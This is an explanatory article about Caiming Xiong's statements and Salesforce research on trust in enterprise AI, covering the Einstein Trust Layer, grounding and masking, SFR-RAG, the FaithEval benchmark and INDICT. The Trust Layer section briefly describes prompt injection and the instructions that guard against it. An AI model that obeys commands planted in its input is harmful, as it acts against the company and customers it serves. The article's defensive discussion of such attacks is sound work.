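# Caiming Xiong's public statements on trust and reliability in enterprise AI, 2023 to 2025

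## Who Caiming Xiong is, and what trust in business AI involves

Caiming Xiong is a computer scientist who helped lead AI research at Salesforce until early 2026 and then co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build AI able to improve itself. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep customer records, sales and service cases. Between 2023 and 2025 Salesforce was adding large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to that software, and Xiong spoke and wrote publicly about what makes these models dependable enough for business. This small body of material consists of a few talks and direct quotations, and a larger number of posts and papers that he signed with colleagues.

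The speaker's biography for Xiong's talk *Bringing Research Models into Production* lists a doctorate in computer science from the University at Buffalo and postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles. Xiong also worked at MetaMind, a deep-learning start-up whose software analysed images and text for businesses, according to The Org's career profile, *Caiming Xiong*. Salesforce bought MetaMind in April 2016, according to *Richard Socher*, Salesforce's page about the start-up's founder. The Org's profile says Xiong joined Salesforce's management as director of AI research, responsible for conversational AI and speech recognition, and later became senior director and then vice president. Salesforce's author page, *Caiming Xiong*, gives a higher title, senior vice president.

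The evidence for the date of his departure is weaker. LabIndex, an online directory of AI laboratories, puts it in early 2026, which fits later press reports. Recursive Superintelligence came out of secrecy on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) named Xiong as one of seven co-founders alongside Socher, who runs the company. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by the Alphabet venture fund that co-led the investment, names the same seven and sets out the reasoning that, because AI consists of code and can now write code, an AI system could run experiments on itself, find its own limitations and rewrite its own codebase. Salesforce's software, by contrast, does jobs such as helping a card company answer its customers' emails.

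### Why a capable model is not enough

A person can discard a bad recipe from a chatbot, but a bank that sends a customer a bad answer has made a statement in its own name. Salesforce reminds buyers in *Trust Layer*, a guide for developers, that they remain responsible for any generated text they share.

The best-known worry is hallucination, in which a large language model (LLM) produces false or invented content stated as fact. An LLM composes text from patterns in its training data. That data does not include whether a particular customer's card application went through last Tuesday, but the model can still produce a fluent answer. The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving the model relevant company data along with the question so that the answer is based on that data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the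 question and adds the best matches to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Grounding depends on good data, since an answer based on an out-of-date help article will also be out of date.

Grounding also makes privacy harder to protect. The details that make an answer accurate are often the ones a company least wants to send elsewhere, and many companies rent their LLM from an outside provider such as OpenAI. Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking* calls this danger data leakage, in which customers' names, card numbers or Social Security numbers reach a third party. Buyers seem to have worried about this at least as much as about wrong answers. Salesforce's training unit *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* lists four questions that a company new to generative AI is likely to ask, three about what happens to its data and one about accuracy.

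Trust also depends on consistent results. An LLM usually picks each word partly by chance, so the same request can get a good reply one time and a poor one the next. Salesforce argued in *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* (May 2025) that this inconsistency is what makes models unreliable to business leaders. An average success rate can hide the problem. If a system handles a certain request correctly 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets eight such requests in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

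Mistakes matter more with agents, AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. An agent might look up an order, check the refund rule, issue the refund and write to the customer. An early mistake carries into the later steps, and there may be no one checking them. Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice president, said in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) that companies try agents in a small trial, then run into problems when they deploy them fully and need them to fit reliably into business processes. At that point, Salesforce had more than 150,000 customers, 12,000 of them for Agentforce, its product for building agents. Distrust is presumably not the only reason the rest held back, since many companies are slow to take up new software.

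### One email through the Einstein Trust Layer

Salesforce addresses much of this with the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of safeguards between company data and a language model. Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023), by Stephan Chandler-Garcia, a content director at the company, gives the fullest account of the original design. A later Salesforce training unit, *Follow the Prompt Journey*, adds a worked example in which Jessica, a service representative at the card company Cumulus Financial, chats with a customer, Dennis Maxfield. Suppose Maxfield had instead emailed to say that he can't upgrade his credit card and to ask whether there is a minimum credit score.

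Jessica opens Maxfield's record and asks for a draft reply. The software picks a prompt template, a set of instructions with blanks, and fills the simple blanks with his name, company, address and five years as a customer from the record. Salesforce calls this secure data retrieval. Jessica's existing permissions apply, so the draft can't use any field she isn't allowed to see. The risk at this point is that an AI feature could let employees get around the company's own access rules.

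The record has nothing about credit scores, so the next step, dynamic grounding, fetches material from elsewhere. A search by meaning finds a knowledge article and copies the relevant passage into the prompt: the applicant's score must exceed the minimum for the card. This is RAG, and it probably does more than any other step to reduce hallucination. In October 2023 Salesforce was still working on this kind of search, and dynamic grounding then relied on predefined queries to databases and other systems.

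The prompt now contains a lot of information about Maxfield, and masking removes much of it. The software looks for patterns, such as the number of digits in a Social Security number, and for fields that the company has classified as sensitive. It replaces each match with a numbered placeholder, so that the first name it finds becomes PERSON_0, and Salesforce keeps a record of what each placeholder stands for. The provider then receives a prompt that doesn't identify the customer. This addresses leakage, but the prompt loses some meaning. In Salesforce's own example, the software replaces "Cumulus credit card" with a placeholder for a card, although the phrase contains no card number or other private information. If a task depended on which company's card the customer wanted to upgrade, the model would lack that information.

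Before sending the prompt, the software adds further instructions, a step called prompt defense. Some direct the model not to answer when it has no data to base an answer on. Others guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into the input to make the model do something its owner didn't intend. Because these instructions are written in ordinary language, they make a bad output less likely but can't rule it out.

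The prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the model's provider, which was OpenAI in the first release. A zero-retention contract requires the provider to discard the prompt and the reply once it has processed them, so it can't train a later model on Maxfield's email. OpenAI would normally keep such text for a while to monitor for abuse. Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* explains that Salesforce took over that monitoring as part of the agreement.

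When the draft comes back, a toxicity check scores it for problems such as hate, violence and profanity, so that the card company doesn't send an abusive message. Salesforce Research, where Xiong worked, built the model behind the check. The 2023 version was a small language model trained on 2.3 million prompts. It ran alongside a simple profanity filter and scored only English text. None of its categories covers whether the draft is true. In the 2023 post, an overall score of 1 meant safest, but in the later training unit 1 means most toxic, so a developer who used the same cut-off for both scales could accept toxic drafts and reject safe ones.

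The software then puts the real names back, and Jessica sees the draft with a link to the source article. She can accept, edit or ignore the draft. An audit trail records the prompt, the model's original output, the toxicity scores and what Jessica did with the draft, all with timestamps. A company that faces a complaint can use the audit trail to reconstruct what happened, though it doesn't prevent problems by itself.

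These steps do the least for consistency. If two customers send Maxfield's question on the same afternoon, no step compares the two drafts, and someone would find a difference only by checking the audit trail for one.

### Changes by 2026, and a limit that remains

By May 2026 Salesforce was using the name Agentforce Trust Layer at the top of its training course. The larger change was to masking, which Salesforce switched off for Agentforce in 2024. The company explains in *LLM Data Masking* that masking slowed agents down and interfered with their planning, and that many customers reported less accurate answers with it on. For example, an agent can't list accounts similar to a given one if masking has hidden the details it needs to compare. Features that draft text for an employee can still use masking, so Jessica's prompt would go out with placeholders in it. If an agent answered Maxfield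 without an employee's help, his name and address could reach the model unmasked.

Salesforce gave up one privacy protection for agents to get more accurate answers. The zero-retention agreement still protects against leakage, as do the access controls and rules that each customer sets. These may well be enough for most companies, but not for one whose regulator forbids it to send the data out, a case Salesforce raises in the worked example. For such a company, the more relevant promise was the plan to run Anthropic's Claude models inside Salesforce's own network, so that customer data never leaves it.

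The toxicity check became stricter over the same period. In 2023 it returned a score to the software that had requested the text and stored that score for review. For agents in Salesforce's marketing product, the check blocks a hateful or abusive reply before the customer sees it, according to Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*. This makes sense when no person like Jessica reviews the reply first.

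None of these changes eliminates hallucinations. Patrick Stokes, an executive vice president for product marketing at Salesforce, told Quartz in April 2024, "I don't think we will ever completely prevent hallucinations." He was promoting Einstein Copilot, a chat assistant, as less prone to them than its rivals because it fetches company data before sending the question to the model. This grounding can make hallucinations less frequent without preventing them entirely. Stokes compared a world without hallucinations to one in which nobody could hack a computer network, and argued for building technology that exposes the failures.

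Salesforce executives sounded more relaxed by late 2025. The trade publication Salesforce Ben interviewed several of them that year at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and headed its article with the quotation "To My Knowledge, We Never Once Had a Hallucination". Brad Arkin, the chief trust officer, said that in many contexts hallucinations are more a usability concern than a security one. Salesforce Ben also asked whether a company's own bad data is the more likely cause when Agentforce goes wrong. The answer matters to whoever has to fix the fault, but makes little difference to a customer who has received the wrong minimum credit score. In early 2026, Salesforce's developer guide still recommended that, in most cases, a human check each response before it reaches end users, which is hard to reconcile with agents that reply to customers on their own.

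### Which words are Xiong's

Xiong appears to have made no public statement about the Trust Layer. The nearest connection is an unsigned page about Salesforce's AI research group, where the company writes "We crafted the Einstein Trust Layer", but a group's statement is poor evidence of one member's opinion. The other evidence about Xiong's views also needs careful reading, because it comes in three kinds that support different conclusions.

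Xiong's own words, in talks and direct quotations, are the best evidence, but they are also the hardest to find. They show what Xiong thought, or at least what Xiong was willing to say as an employee of a company with products to sell. A title alone is weak evidence. *Bringing Research Models into Production* shows that Xiong discussed moving research from the laboratory into products, but not what Xiong concluded about it.

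Co-signed statements are posts and papers that name Xiong as one of several authors. A typical one announces xLAM, a family of Salesforce models for agents, and lists Huan Wang, Shelby Heinecke, Juan Carlos Niebles and Xiong as authors. Another is the paper on CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 test of agents on business tasks. Readers can reasonably take such a text as a position Xiong shared, but they can't tell from it who wrote which sentence, and in AI research the last author listed is often a senior person who supervised the work.

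Company statements that don't name Xiong, such as Chandler-Garcia's walk-through, Xu's remarks about predictability and Stokes's concession, are good evidence of what the products did and of the problems Salesforce was working on while Xiong was there. They aren't evidence of Xiong's own views, even when they resemble something Xiong signed. For example, Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, said in a Salesforce story that the problems that matter most to businesses now lie in the whole system and no longer in the model. A 2023 essay on open-source models on Xiong's author page makes a similar point, but Savarese's remark is evidence only of what Savarese thought.

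## The 2023 argument that a good model is not yet a dependable product

The essay is Salesforce's *Open Source and the Future of Enterprise AI*, and Xiong seems to have shared the byline with Silvio Savarese. The essay's own page shows neither a date nor an author. The index of the Salesforce AI Research blog dates it 25 September 2023 and lists only Savarese, but the index gives one name per post. It lists the xLAM announcement under Huan Wang alone, for example, though four people signed it. Savarese's and Xiong's author pages at Salesforce both include the essay. A closing note acknowledges Alex Michael's help with the writing. The essay is best read as a co-signed statement, probably with Savarese as lead author.

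Savarese and Xiong discuss open-source models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run, unlike closed models, which companies can only rent. They welcome open models as cheap and accessible, and they see the appeal for businesses that want more control and privacy than a rented model allows. But they argue that having a good model is only a starting point, and they give four reasons.

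### Four obstacles between a model and a product

They start with trust and safety. Biased, toxic or unreliable output is a liability for any company, and copyright adds a problem that is harder to fix. Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of text. A single news article therefore leaves faint traces across a huge number of weights, and those same weights also carry traces of millions of other texts. If the article's owner objects, there is no passage to delete. The sure remedy is to train the model again without the article, but a company that downloaded the finished model usually has neither the full training data nor the money. (Savarese and Xiong speak of hundreds of millions of weights, which is low even for 2023. Xiong's group had released a model with seven billion that summer.)

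They think this alone may rule out ready-trained open models for many companies. The risk is real, but it applies just as much to closed models, whose buyers often know even less about the training data. The practical difference is probably that a closed model's provider can promise by contract to cover a customer's costs if a copyright owner sues, while open models generally come with no such promise.

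The second obstacle, infrastructure, is mostly about data. A model has to respect the company's access rules and privacy obligations, which Salesforce's Trust Layer is meant to ensure. It also needs something specific to write about. A stock model has learned how marketing emails in general read, so a campaign it writes for one shop will suit almost any other. Savarese and Xiong call such emails bland and impersonal. They propose using "harmonized" data, meaning records from different systems that the company has made consistent, so that one customer doesn't appear as three. With enough of it, they argue, the same model can write in the company's own voice and add personal touches. They also want administrators to be able to run A/B tests, which send some requests to one model and some to another and compare the results.

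The third is fine-tuning, which means training a ready-made model further for a particular industry or task. A company can change all the weights or use a cheaper method such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Savarese and Xiong name two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. In overfitting, the model learns its training examples too closely, so a card company's model might repeat last year's fees because they appeared in so many old replies. In catastrophic forgetting, the new training overwrites abilities the model already had.

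The *XGen-7B Technical Report* (Nijkamp, Xie and colleagues, 2023), from Xiong's own group, shows how much depends on the choice of training examples. The group fine-tuned two versions of one base model. The first was trained on complex instructions rewritten by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the second on general public conversations and tasks involving long documents. GPT-4 then compared each version's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and rated the first version's answers better 69% of the time and the second's 57%. The order reversed on summarising long screenplays, where the second version scored 29.3 and the first 9.0 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. This was unsurprising, since the second version had been trained on similar screenplay material. But a company that had chosen between the two using the first test would have picked the worse one for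 long documents.

The last obstacle is choosing the right problem, such as reliably summarising a busy Slack channel for an employee who has fallen behind, or picking which customers a marketing campaign should target. Savarese and Xiong say many customers don't know such uses are possible until someone shows them. The choice of task also determines the cost, because a large model can be too expensive to run, while a small one tuned for a narrow task may do nearly as well or better. The group had some evidence for this. Salesforce reported in September 2023 that CodeGen2.5, a small model that writes code, performed on par with models of 15 or 16 billion weights.

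CodeGen also shows what work a product needs beyond the model. Salesforce's *Inside CodeGen, Our In-House Open Source LLM* (2023) describes how the company turned CodeGen into an assistant for programmers. Engineers gave the model access to the file open on the programmer's screen, and to the customer's own data definitions if the programmer mentioned them in the request. They kept prompts and generated code inside Salesforce's systems and used customer feedback to decide how to tune the model further. That November, Salesforce was still only planning to ground the model more fully in each customer's setup, so the work was unfinished even though the company owned both the model and the platform around it.

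### Xiong's own words about a testbed

Thirteen days before the essay, Salesforce (2023) quoted Xiong, then vice president of AI research and applied AI, in a newsroom story about its research group. Xiong said that the scale of customers, use cases and stored data made Salesforce "an amazing testbed for enterprise AI". Xiong added that thousands of companies ran their businesses on the software and produced large amounts of data, and that "AI is excellent at analyzing huge amounts of data, while humans aren't."

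In the essay, Savarese and Xiong attribute Salesforce's advantage to decades of experience with customers, which any long-established software company could claim. Xiong's point on 12 September about variety and scale is more specific. A university laboratory can test a model on public exam questions, but it can't easily find out how the model handles the incomplete records and unusual practices of thousands of businesses. A product that did well in a demonstration is likely to fail when it meets them.

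That is a generous reading, because Xiong didn't mention failure. In the quotation, he doesn't discuss hallucination, how Salesforce would measure reliability, or what result would stop it from releasing a feature. He also doesn't mention permission, though the data in this testbed belongs to Salesforce's customers and any wrong answers would go to those customers' customers. The quotation is only a few sentences in a promotional story, so the omissions don't show that he thought these things unimportant. In an unsigned passage elsewhere in the story, Salesforce claims that models become more capable and reliable as they train on more data and interactions. That would connect the testbed to trust, but Xiong may not have made the claim.

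This seems to be the only dated remark about enterprise AI in Xiong's own words from 2023, in English or Chinese, including on X. The conference organiser Kisaco Research lists Xiong as a speaker on enterprise AI and machine learning at scale, but the listing is undated, may be from 2022 and includes nothing Xiong said. The other 2023 items on Xiong's Salesforce author page are technical announcements, including one about image generation. Savarese's December 2023 essay on small models appears under Savarese's name in the blog index and isn't on Xiong's page, so the views in it shouldn't count as Xiong's.

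### How much of the argument depends on who is selling

The essay concludes that it takes an organisation like Salesforce to get the full power of AI, including the ability to trust it. Salesforce sells that service, so it is worth asking which parts of the argument a reader could accept from someone with nothing to sell.

Most of the mechanisms in the argument are credible even to a reader who doesn't trust Salesforce. A model can't know a shop's customers without the shop's data, and a chatbot that ignores access rules will leak secrets. The XGen experiment provides numerical evidence for the warning about fine-tuning. Outside Salesforce, the trade publication TechTarget's *Open source AI* similarly advises that companies adopting open models still have to solve problems of governance, security and operations.

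But these are mostly problems with models in general. Salesforce's first generative products ran on OpenAI's closed models, and the company had to build the Trust Layer around those too. In the essay, Savarese and Xiong compare an open model on its own with a complete service. It would be fairer to compare Salesforce's service with a product that another competent firm has built from an open model.

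Other firms were already trying this with Xiong's own model. XGen-7B had 25 authors, and Xiong was one of three co-leads who coordinated the project. Analytics India Magazine reported that the group released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. In August 2023 the search-software company SearchUnify (2023) announced that it had compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, because the original needed so much computing power that it responded slowly. The announcement was a press release advertising the company's own skill. Still, it supports half of the essay, because the model did need expert work before it was practical, and weakens the other half, because the experts didn't work for Salesforce.

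The XGen paper also differs from the essay in tone. Nijkamp and colleagues complain that most high-performing models are "confined behind proprietary walls", and hope that open ones will have a significant effect on business. The two positions are compatible, since a research group can give away a model and still think that most companies will need help with it. Nijkamp and colleagues also warn that XGen-7B, like other LLMs, still had problems with bias, toxicity and hallucination, which supports the essay's point about its first obstacle.

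Savarese and Xiong's claims about Salesforce are the ones that most serve the company's interest. They say that Salesforce spends as much time making its models safe as building them, but give no figures. They also say that open source is "simply a non-starter" for businesses that need the very best performance or have an unusual enough problem, and that these businesses must build their own models from scratch, alone or with a partner like Salesforce.

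Salesforce's later practice doesn't fit that last claim very well. In 2026 Salesforce said it had studied its agents' work and found the same few steps in almost every job, such as screening a request for attacks, working out what the user wanted and checking the answer. It tuned an existing open-source model for each step, in large part because of cost. According to Constellation Research's *Rightsizing open models may cut your AI inference spend*, Agentforce had run on a single rented model 18 months earlier, and the bill rose with traffic. This supports what Savarese and Xiong wrote in 2023 about small models on narrow tasks. It also shows that a company with very demanding needs can do a lot by tuning open models instead of training everything from scratch.

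### How far open models trail

Savarese and Xiong wrote that even the best open models tended to trail the state of the art by "small but meaningful margins". If anything, this understated the gap in 2023. The XGen paper reports a test of chat assistants in which GPT-4 graded answers out of ten. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, and the best open model in the comparison, Vicuna-33B, scored 7.12. The better version of XGen-7B, a deliberately small model, scored 5.69. GPT-4 may have favoured its own style, and the comparison leaves out Meta's larger Llama 2 models, which had come out that July, but the gap of almost two points between GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B is still hard to call small.

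The description fits better now because the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. TechTarget reports that many open models perform well enough for business use and that some rival closed ones. Decagon's *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* puts the gap between the best of each in the low single digits, presumably percentage points on standard tests. It adds that Chinese labs release open models close to the frontier every few weeks. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents and so competes with Salesforce, runs about 90% of its own workloads on open models.

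Whether such a gap matters depends on the job. A card company answering questions about minimum credit scores would hardly notice it, and would gain more from keeping its help articles up to date. A security team has more reason to worry, because attackers may be using the stronger model. The essay's claim that these margins "can mean everything" for large companies is therefore still true of some work, but probably much less than the essay implied.

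Decagon reports that open models' share of enterprise spending on LLMs fell from 19% to 11% in a year. If capability had been the main thing holding open models back, companies should have moved towards them as they caught up. Spending is a poor measure of use, since open models tend to be cheaper, and Decagon has its own product to promote. But the fall is at least what one would expect if Savarese and Xiong were right that the model is the easier part, and that most companies would rather pay someone else to do the rest.

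## The 2024 work on keeping answers faithful to company documents

In 2023 Savarese and Xiong argued that a model needs a company's own data to be much use to that company. By September 2024 Xiong's research group was working on the next problem, which is that a model can have the right document in its prompt and still give an answer that doesn't match it. The group calls an answer "faithful" if it agrees with the documents supplied, whether or not those documents are true.

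Salesforce announced SFR-RAG, a small model for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in a blog post of 17 September 2024 titled *Building Contextually Faithful RAG Applications with SFR-RAG*. It claimed that the model was "less prone to hallucination than alternatives", and called this the most important criterion for a reliable RAG application.

The SFR-RAG post seems to be about the closest Xiong came in 2024 to a public statement on hallucination, and someone else probably wrote it. The post has no byline. It appears on Xiong's author page, but the research blog lists it under Xuan-Phi Nguyen, and Salesforce's *Shafiq Joty* credits SFR-RAG to the language group that Joty directs. Xiong is listed ninth of ten authors on the accompanying paper. There is no known interview, talk or X post from that year in which Xiong discusses hallucination or grounding, so the 2024 evidence consists of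 co-signed statements.

### Training a model to use the documents it gets

Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of training in *SFR-RAG*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference learning, it gets a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to make the better one more likely. They wanted the model, among other things, to pick an exact fact out of a passage, ignore passages that look relevant but aren't, combine facts from several documents, cite sources, and decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer.

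Salesforce's researchers also changed the format of the conversation. Chat models usually work with three labelled roles: the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. A RAG model also has to handle retrieved documents and its own intermediate reasoning, and developers usually put both in the assistant's turn. Salesforce objects that customers may then see private data from those steps. Software also has to find the final answer by looking for keywords, which the model may fail to write. Training is awkward too, because engineers have to mark which parts of the turn to skip so that the model learns to write good answers but not to reproduce the retrieved documents.

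SFR-RAG has two extra roles. "Thought" holds the reasoning and any requests to use tools, and "Observation" holds the retrieved material, so a developer can show or hide either one. The separation should also make it easier to train the model to ignore commands an attacker planted in a document, though Salesforce reports no test of this in the post.

For the main evaluation, the group ran seven existing question-answering tests under the same settings and called the collection ContextualBench. SFR-RAG, with nine billion weights, had the highest average score and came first on three of the seven tests. It also beat Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion weights, on almost all of them. These were good results for a small model in September 2024, but SFR-RAG was still at the research stage. Salesforce said access was coming "soon" and told customers not to base purchases on it.

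Salesforce also reported that SFR-RAG scored higher than its competitors in all three categories of FaithEval, a test of faithfulness. FaithEval's seven authors had all signed the SFR-RAG paper as well. The scores may well be right, but a model has an advantage when the people who train it know which failures the test measures. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, didn't have that advantage.

### FaithEval's three conditions

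*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model does when the documents it receives are defective. Xiong is the sixth of its seven authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. To illustrate its three conditions, suppose a customer asks an online shop how long the refund period is.

In the unanswerable condition, the documents are relevant but lack the answer. For example, the search might find a page that explains how to pack a return and which items qualify but gives no time limit. The faithful reply is that the documents don't give the return period. A model that replies "30 days" because many shops allow that is guessing, and its answer is unfaithful even if it is right.

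In the inconsistent condition, the documents contradict each other. One help page gives 30 days and another gives 60. The faithful reply gives both figures and points out the conflict, without picking one.

The counterfactual condition uses documents that contradict common knowledge. If the shop's policy gives a refund period of 900 days, the faithful reply is 900 days, even though that looks like a typing error for 90. FaithEval's own cases are more extreme. In one, a passage explains at length that wood is magnetic, and the question is why a branch floats.

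The benchmark has about 4,900 questions, of which 2,400 are unanswerable, 1,500 inconsistent and 1,000 counterfactual. For the first two groups, Ming and colleagues took passages from ten existing question-answering datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite them, either removing the evidence for the answer or adding false evidence for a different one. A second model checked the results, then three paid workers judged each item by majority vote. The counterfactual group comes from school science questions, for which GPT-4o wrote passages supporting a wrong answer.

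The prompt told models to use only the information provided. It also told them to write "unknown" if the answer was missing, or "conflict" if the documents disagreed. The team tested 18 chat models released by 10 September 2024. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of replies containing the exact word requested.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 94.4 |
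| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8 | 85.5 |
| Command R+ | 39.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Phi-3 medium | 7.4 | 4.0 |

Even the best model failed to abstain more than a third of the time. Admitting that an answer is missing and noticing a contradiction also seem to be fairly separate abilities. Gemma 2 27B beat GPT-4 Turbo at the first but was far worse at the second. A company that tested a model only on missing answers would learn little about how it handles conflicting help pages.

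Performance on ordinary documents was also a poor guide to whether a model would abstain when the evidence was missing. Phi-3 medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages, close to the best score of 80.1%, but abstained on only 7.4% after the evidence was removed. Some of that failure was a matter of wording, since its score rose to 25.3% when Ming and colleagues accepted other phrases for "unknown". But their list of accepted phrases includes the bare word "not", which could easily appear in a wrong answer, so the true figure is probably between 7.4% and 25.3%.

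GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the counterfactual questions when it answered from memory, but when given a passage that supported a different answer, it chose that answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough.

One remedy Ming and colleagues tried was to ask models for a brief answer followed by step-by-step reasoning. This raised scores in the unanswerable and inconsistent conditions, though the best model still scored only 71.8% on the unanswerable questions. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better judgement, because the scoring accepts any reply that contains the right word, and a longer reply is more likely to contain it.

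When the team added the warning about conflicts to questions whose documents were consistent, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. Most refund questions presumably have one clear answer in one document, so a shop that adds such a warning could lose more correct answers than it gains, depending on how often its documents disagree.

### A faithful answer can be false

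Suppose the shop cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 in January but left the old help page up, and the search finds only that page. If the model replies "60 days", FaithEval's method would mark the reply correct because it is faithful to the page. But the reply is false, and a customer who relies on it and returns a coat on day 45 will be refused. A model that ignored the page and guessed 30 days would have given the right answer, even though it was unfaithful to the page.

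More training like SFR-RAG's can't fix this, because the model is already doing what that training rewards. The shop has to remove the old page or label it so that the search skips it. If the search finds both pages, the documents are inconsistent, and a very faithful model will report the conflict. A good employee would check the dates and give the newer figure, which is more useful than any answer FaithEval counts as correct in that case.

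Salesforce had a similar experience. Shibani Ahuja, a senior vice president for IT strategy, told Salesforce Ben that when the company first put Agentforce on its own help site, staff thought the agent was hallucinating. Ahuja said that conflicting or chaotic data can produce what looks like a hallucination.

The difference between faithfulness and truth also affects how worrying GPT-4o's 47.5% is. If a document claims that wood is magnetic, many users would rather the model ignored the claim. Companies have a better reason to want the model to follow their documents, because they set their own prices and policies. A model that "corrects" an unusual refund period to a normal one is stating a policy the company doesn't have. So the counterfactual score measures a behaviour businesses need, but it uses science questions, where they might reasonably want the opposite.

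### What later research found

Other researchers quickly took up FaithEval. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes all three of its conditions. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, reports the same weakness on counterfactual passages, where models often fall back on common knowledge. *Thomson* (2026) applies the benchmark to legal work but keeps only the unanswerable and inconsistent questions, which correspond to incomplete case files and contradictory search results. That seems sensible, because a model that accepts every claim in a case file would be of little use to lawyers.

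Several teams have tried to train models to give faithful answers, with mixed results. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) describes generating realistic unfaithful answers and teaching a model to tell them from faithful ones. Human judges found the model's long answers significantly more faithful than those from the alternatives.

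Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers, can make it less accurate. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) reports results for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights after supervised fine-tuning alone. Its accuracy fell on all four sets of RAG questions, from 60.2% to 26.3% on one of them. The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead. Extra reasoning appears to help only modestly in the same comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained six points on one set when it reasoned first, but its score changed by less than two points on each of the others.

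*FaithfulRAG* (2025) makes the more basic objection that pushing a model to trust its documents also makes it more likely to misread them. It proposes having the model compare the document with its own knowledge fact by fact before answering. This reduced overconfident errors by 6.8% and mistaken matches by 1.6% on average. It also makes the model less strictly faithful, since the model may now reject a document that seems implausible, such as a shop's real policy of allowing refunds for 900 days.

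Researchers have also tightened the definition of faithfulness. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests each question twice, once with enough evidence and once without, and requires the model to answer the first time and abstain the second. This is stricter than averaging the two conditions separately. A model that answers 80% of questions when the evidence is present and abstains on 60% when it is missing may do both on as few as 40% of them, because the failures may fall on different questions. The pairing also exposes a model that scores well by refusing everything. *GRACE* (2026) checks every step of a model's reasoning against the documents, which can catch a sound final answer that rests on an invented step.

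Another approach is to detect unfaithful answers without changing the model. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Guangzhi Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) look for signs of hallucination in the model's internal activity as it writes. (Guangzhi Xiong, of the University of Virginia, is a different person from Caiming Xiong.) They note that models still hallucinate even with retrieved evidence, which is the problem SFR-RAG was meant to reduce.

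### INDICT and a different kind of safety

Xiong also co-wrote *INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), as third of five authors. The paper aims to make AI-written programs safer by addressing both code with security holes and code that helps an attacker. Neither danger has much to do with whether an answer matches a document.

INDICT uses two critics to review a model's draft code. Both are copies of the same model with different instructions. The safety critic looks only for security risks, and the helpfulness critic checks whether the code does what the user wanted. The safety critic goes first, the helpfulness critic responds after seeing its comments, and each can search the web or other sources for support. The original model then revises the code using a summary of their discussion. The system runs the revised code, and the critics discuss the results and prompt another revision.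 The first discussion must come before the code runs because insecure code could delete files or change someone's access rights as soon as it starts.

INDICT raised the share of GPT-4o mini's programs free of known security weaknesses from 78.2% to 90.9%. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred INDICT's code to the model's unaided code 81.4% of the time. Le and colleagues also tested INDICT outside programming, on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Command R's share of harmless replies rose from 23.6% to 51.5%, but almost half were still harmful.

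The experiments support having two critics. In a test with Command R, the safety critic alone raised the share of secure code from 63.0% to 76.6% but barely improved helpfulness. The helpfulness critic alone did roughly the reverse. Using both, before and after running the code, gave the highest share of secure code, 81.8%, and the best average of the two scores. Using both only after running the code scored higher on helpfulness, at 72.0% against 68.9%. Web search and the other outside tools added much less to security, between 0.4 and 5 percentage points depending on the model. The drawback is that every draft needs several more calls to a model, and the team allowed up to five rounds.

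INDICT's critics are grounded partly in retrieved information, but the tests don't measure faithfulness to a company's documents. If the shop asked for a program to approve refunds, INDICT might well stop an intruder from using it to steal customer records, but the program could still approve refunds for 60 days because the old help page gave that figure.

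## The 2025 evidence on how often agents complete business and computer tasks

From 2024, Xiong's group worked increasingly on AI models that take actions, known as agents, and on measuring how often they complete tasks. An agent that misreads a shop's refund policy can pay out money, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake gives the customer wrong information.

Wang, Heinecke and colleagues announced one family of such models, xLAM, in an undated Salesforce post that Xiong co-signed. The post links to a technical report, *xLAM* by Zhang, Lan and colleagues (September 2024), which lists Xiong as last author. The models specialise in function calling. A developer lists software functions in the prompt, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. For a refund, the model might choose a function that looks up orders and fill in the order number. Ordinary software then runs the function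 and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses the next step.

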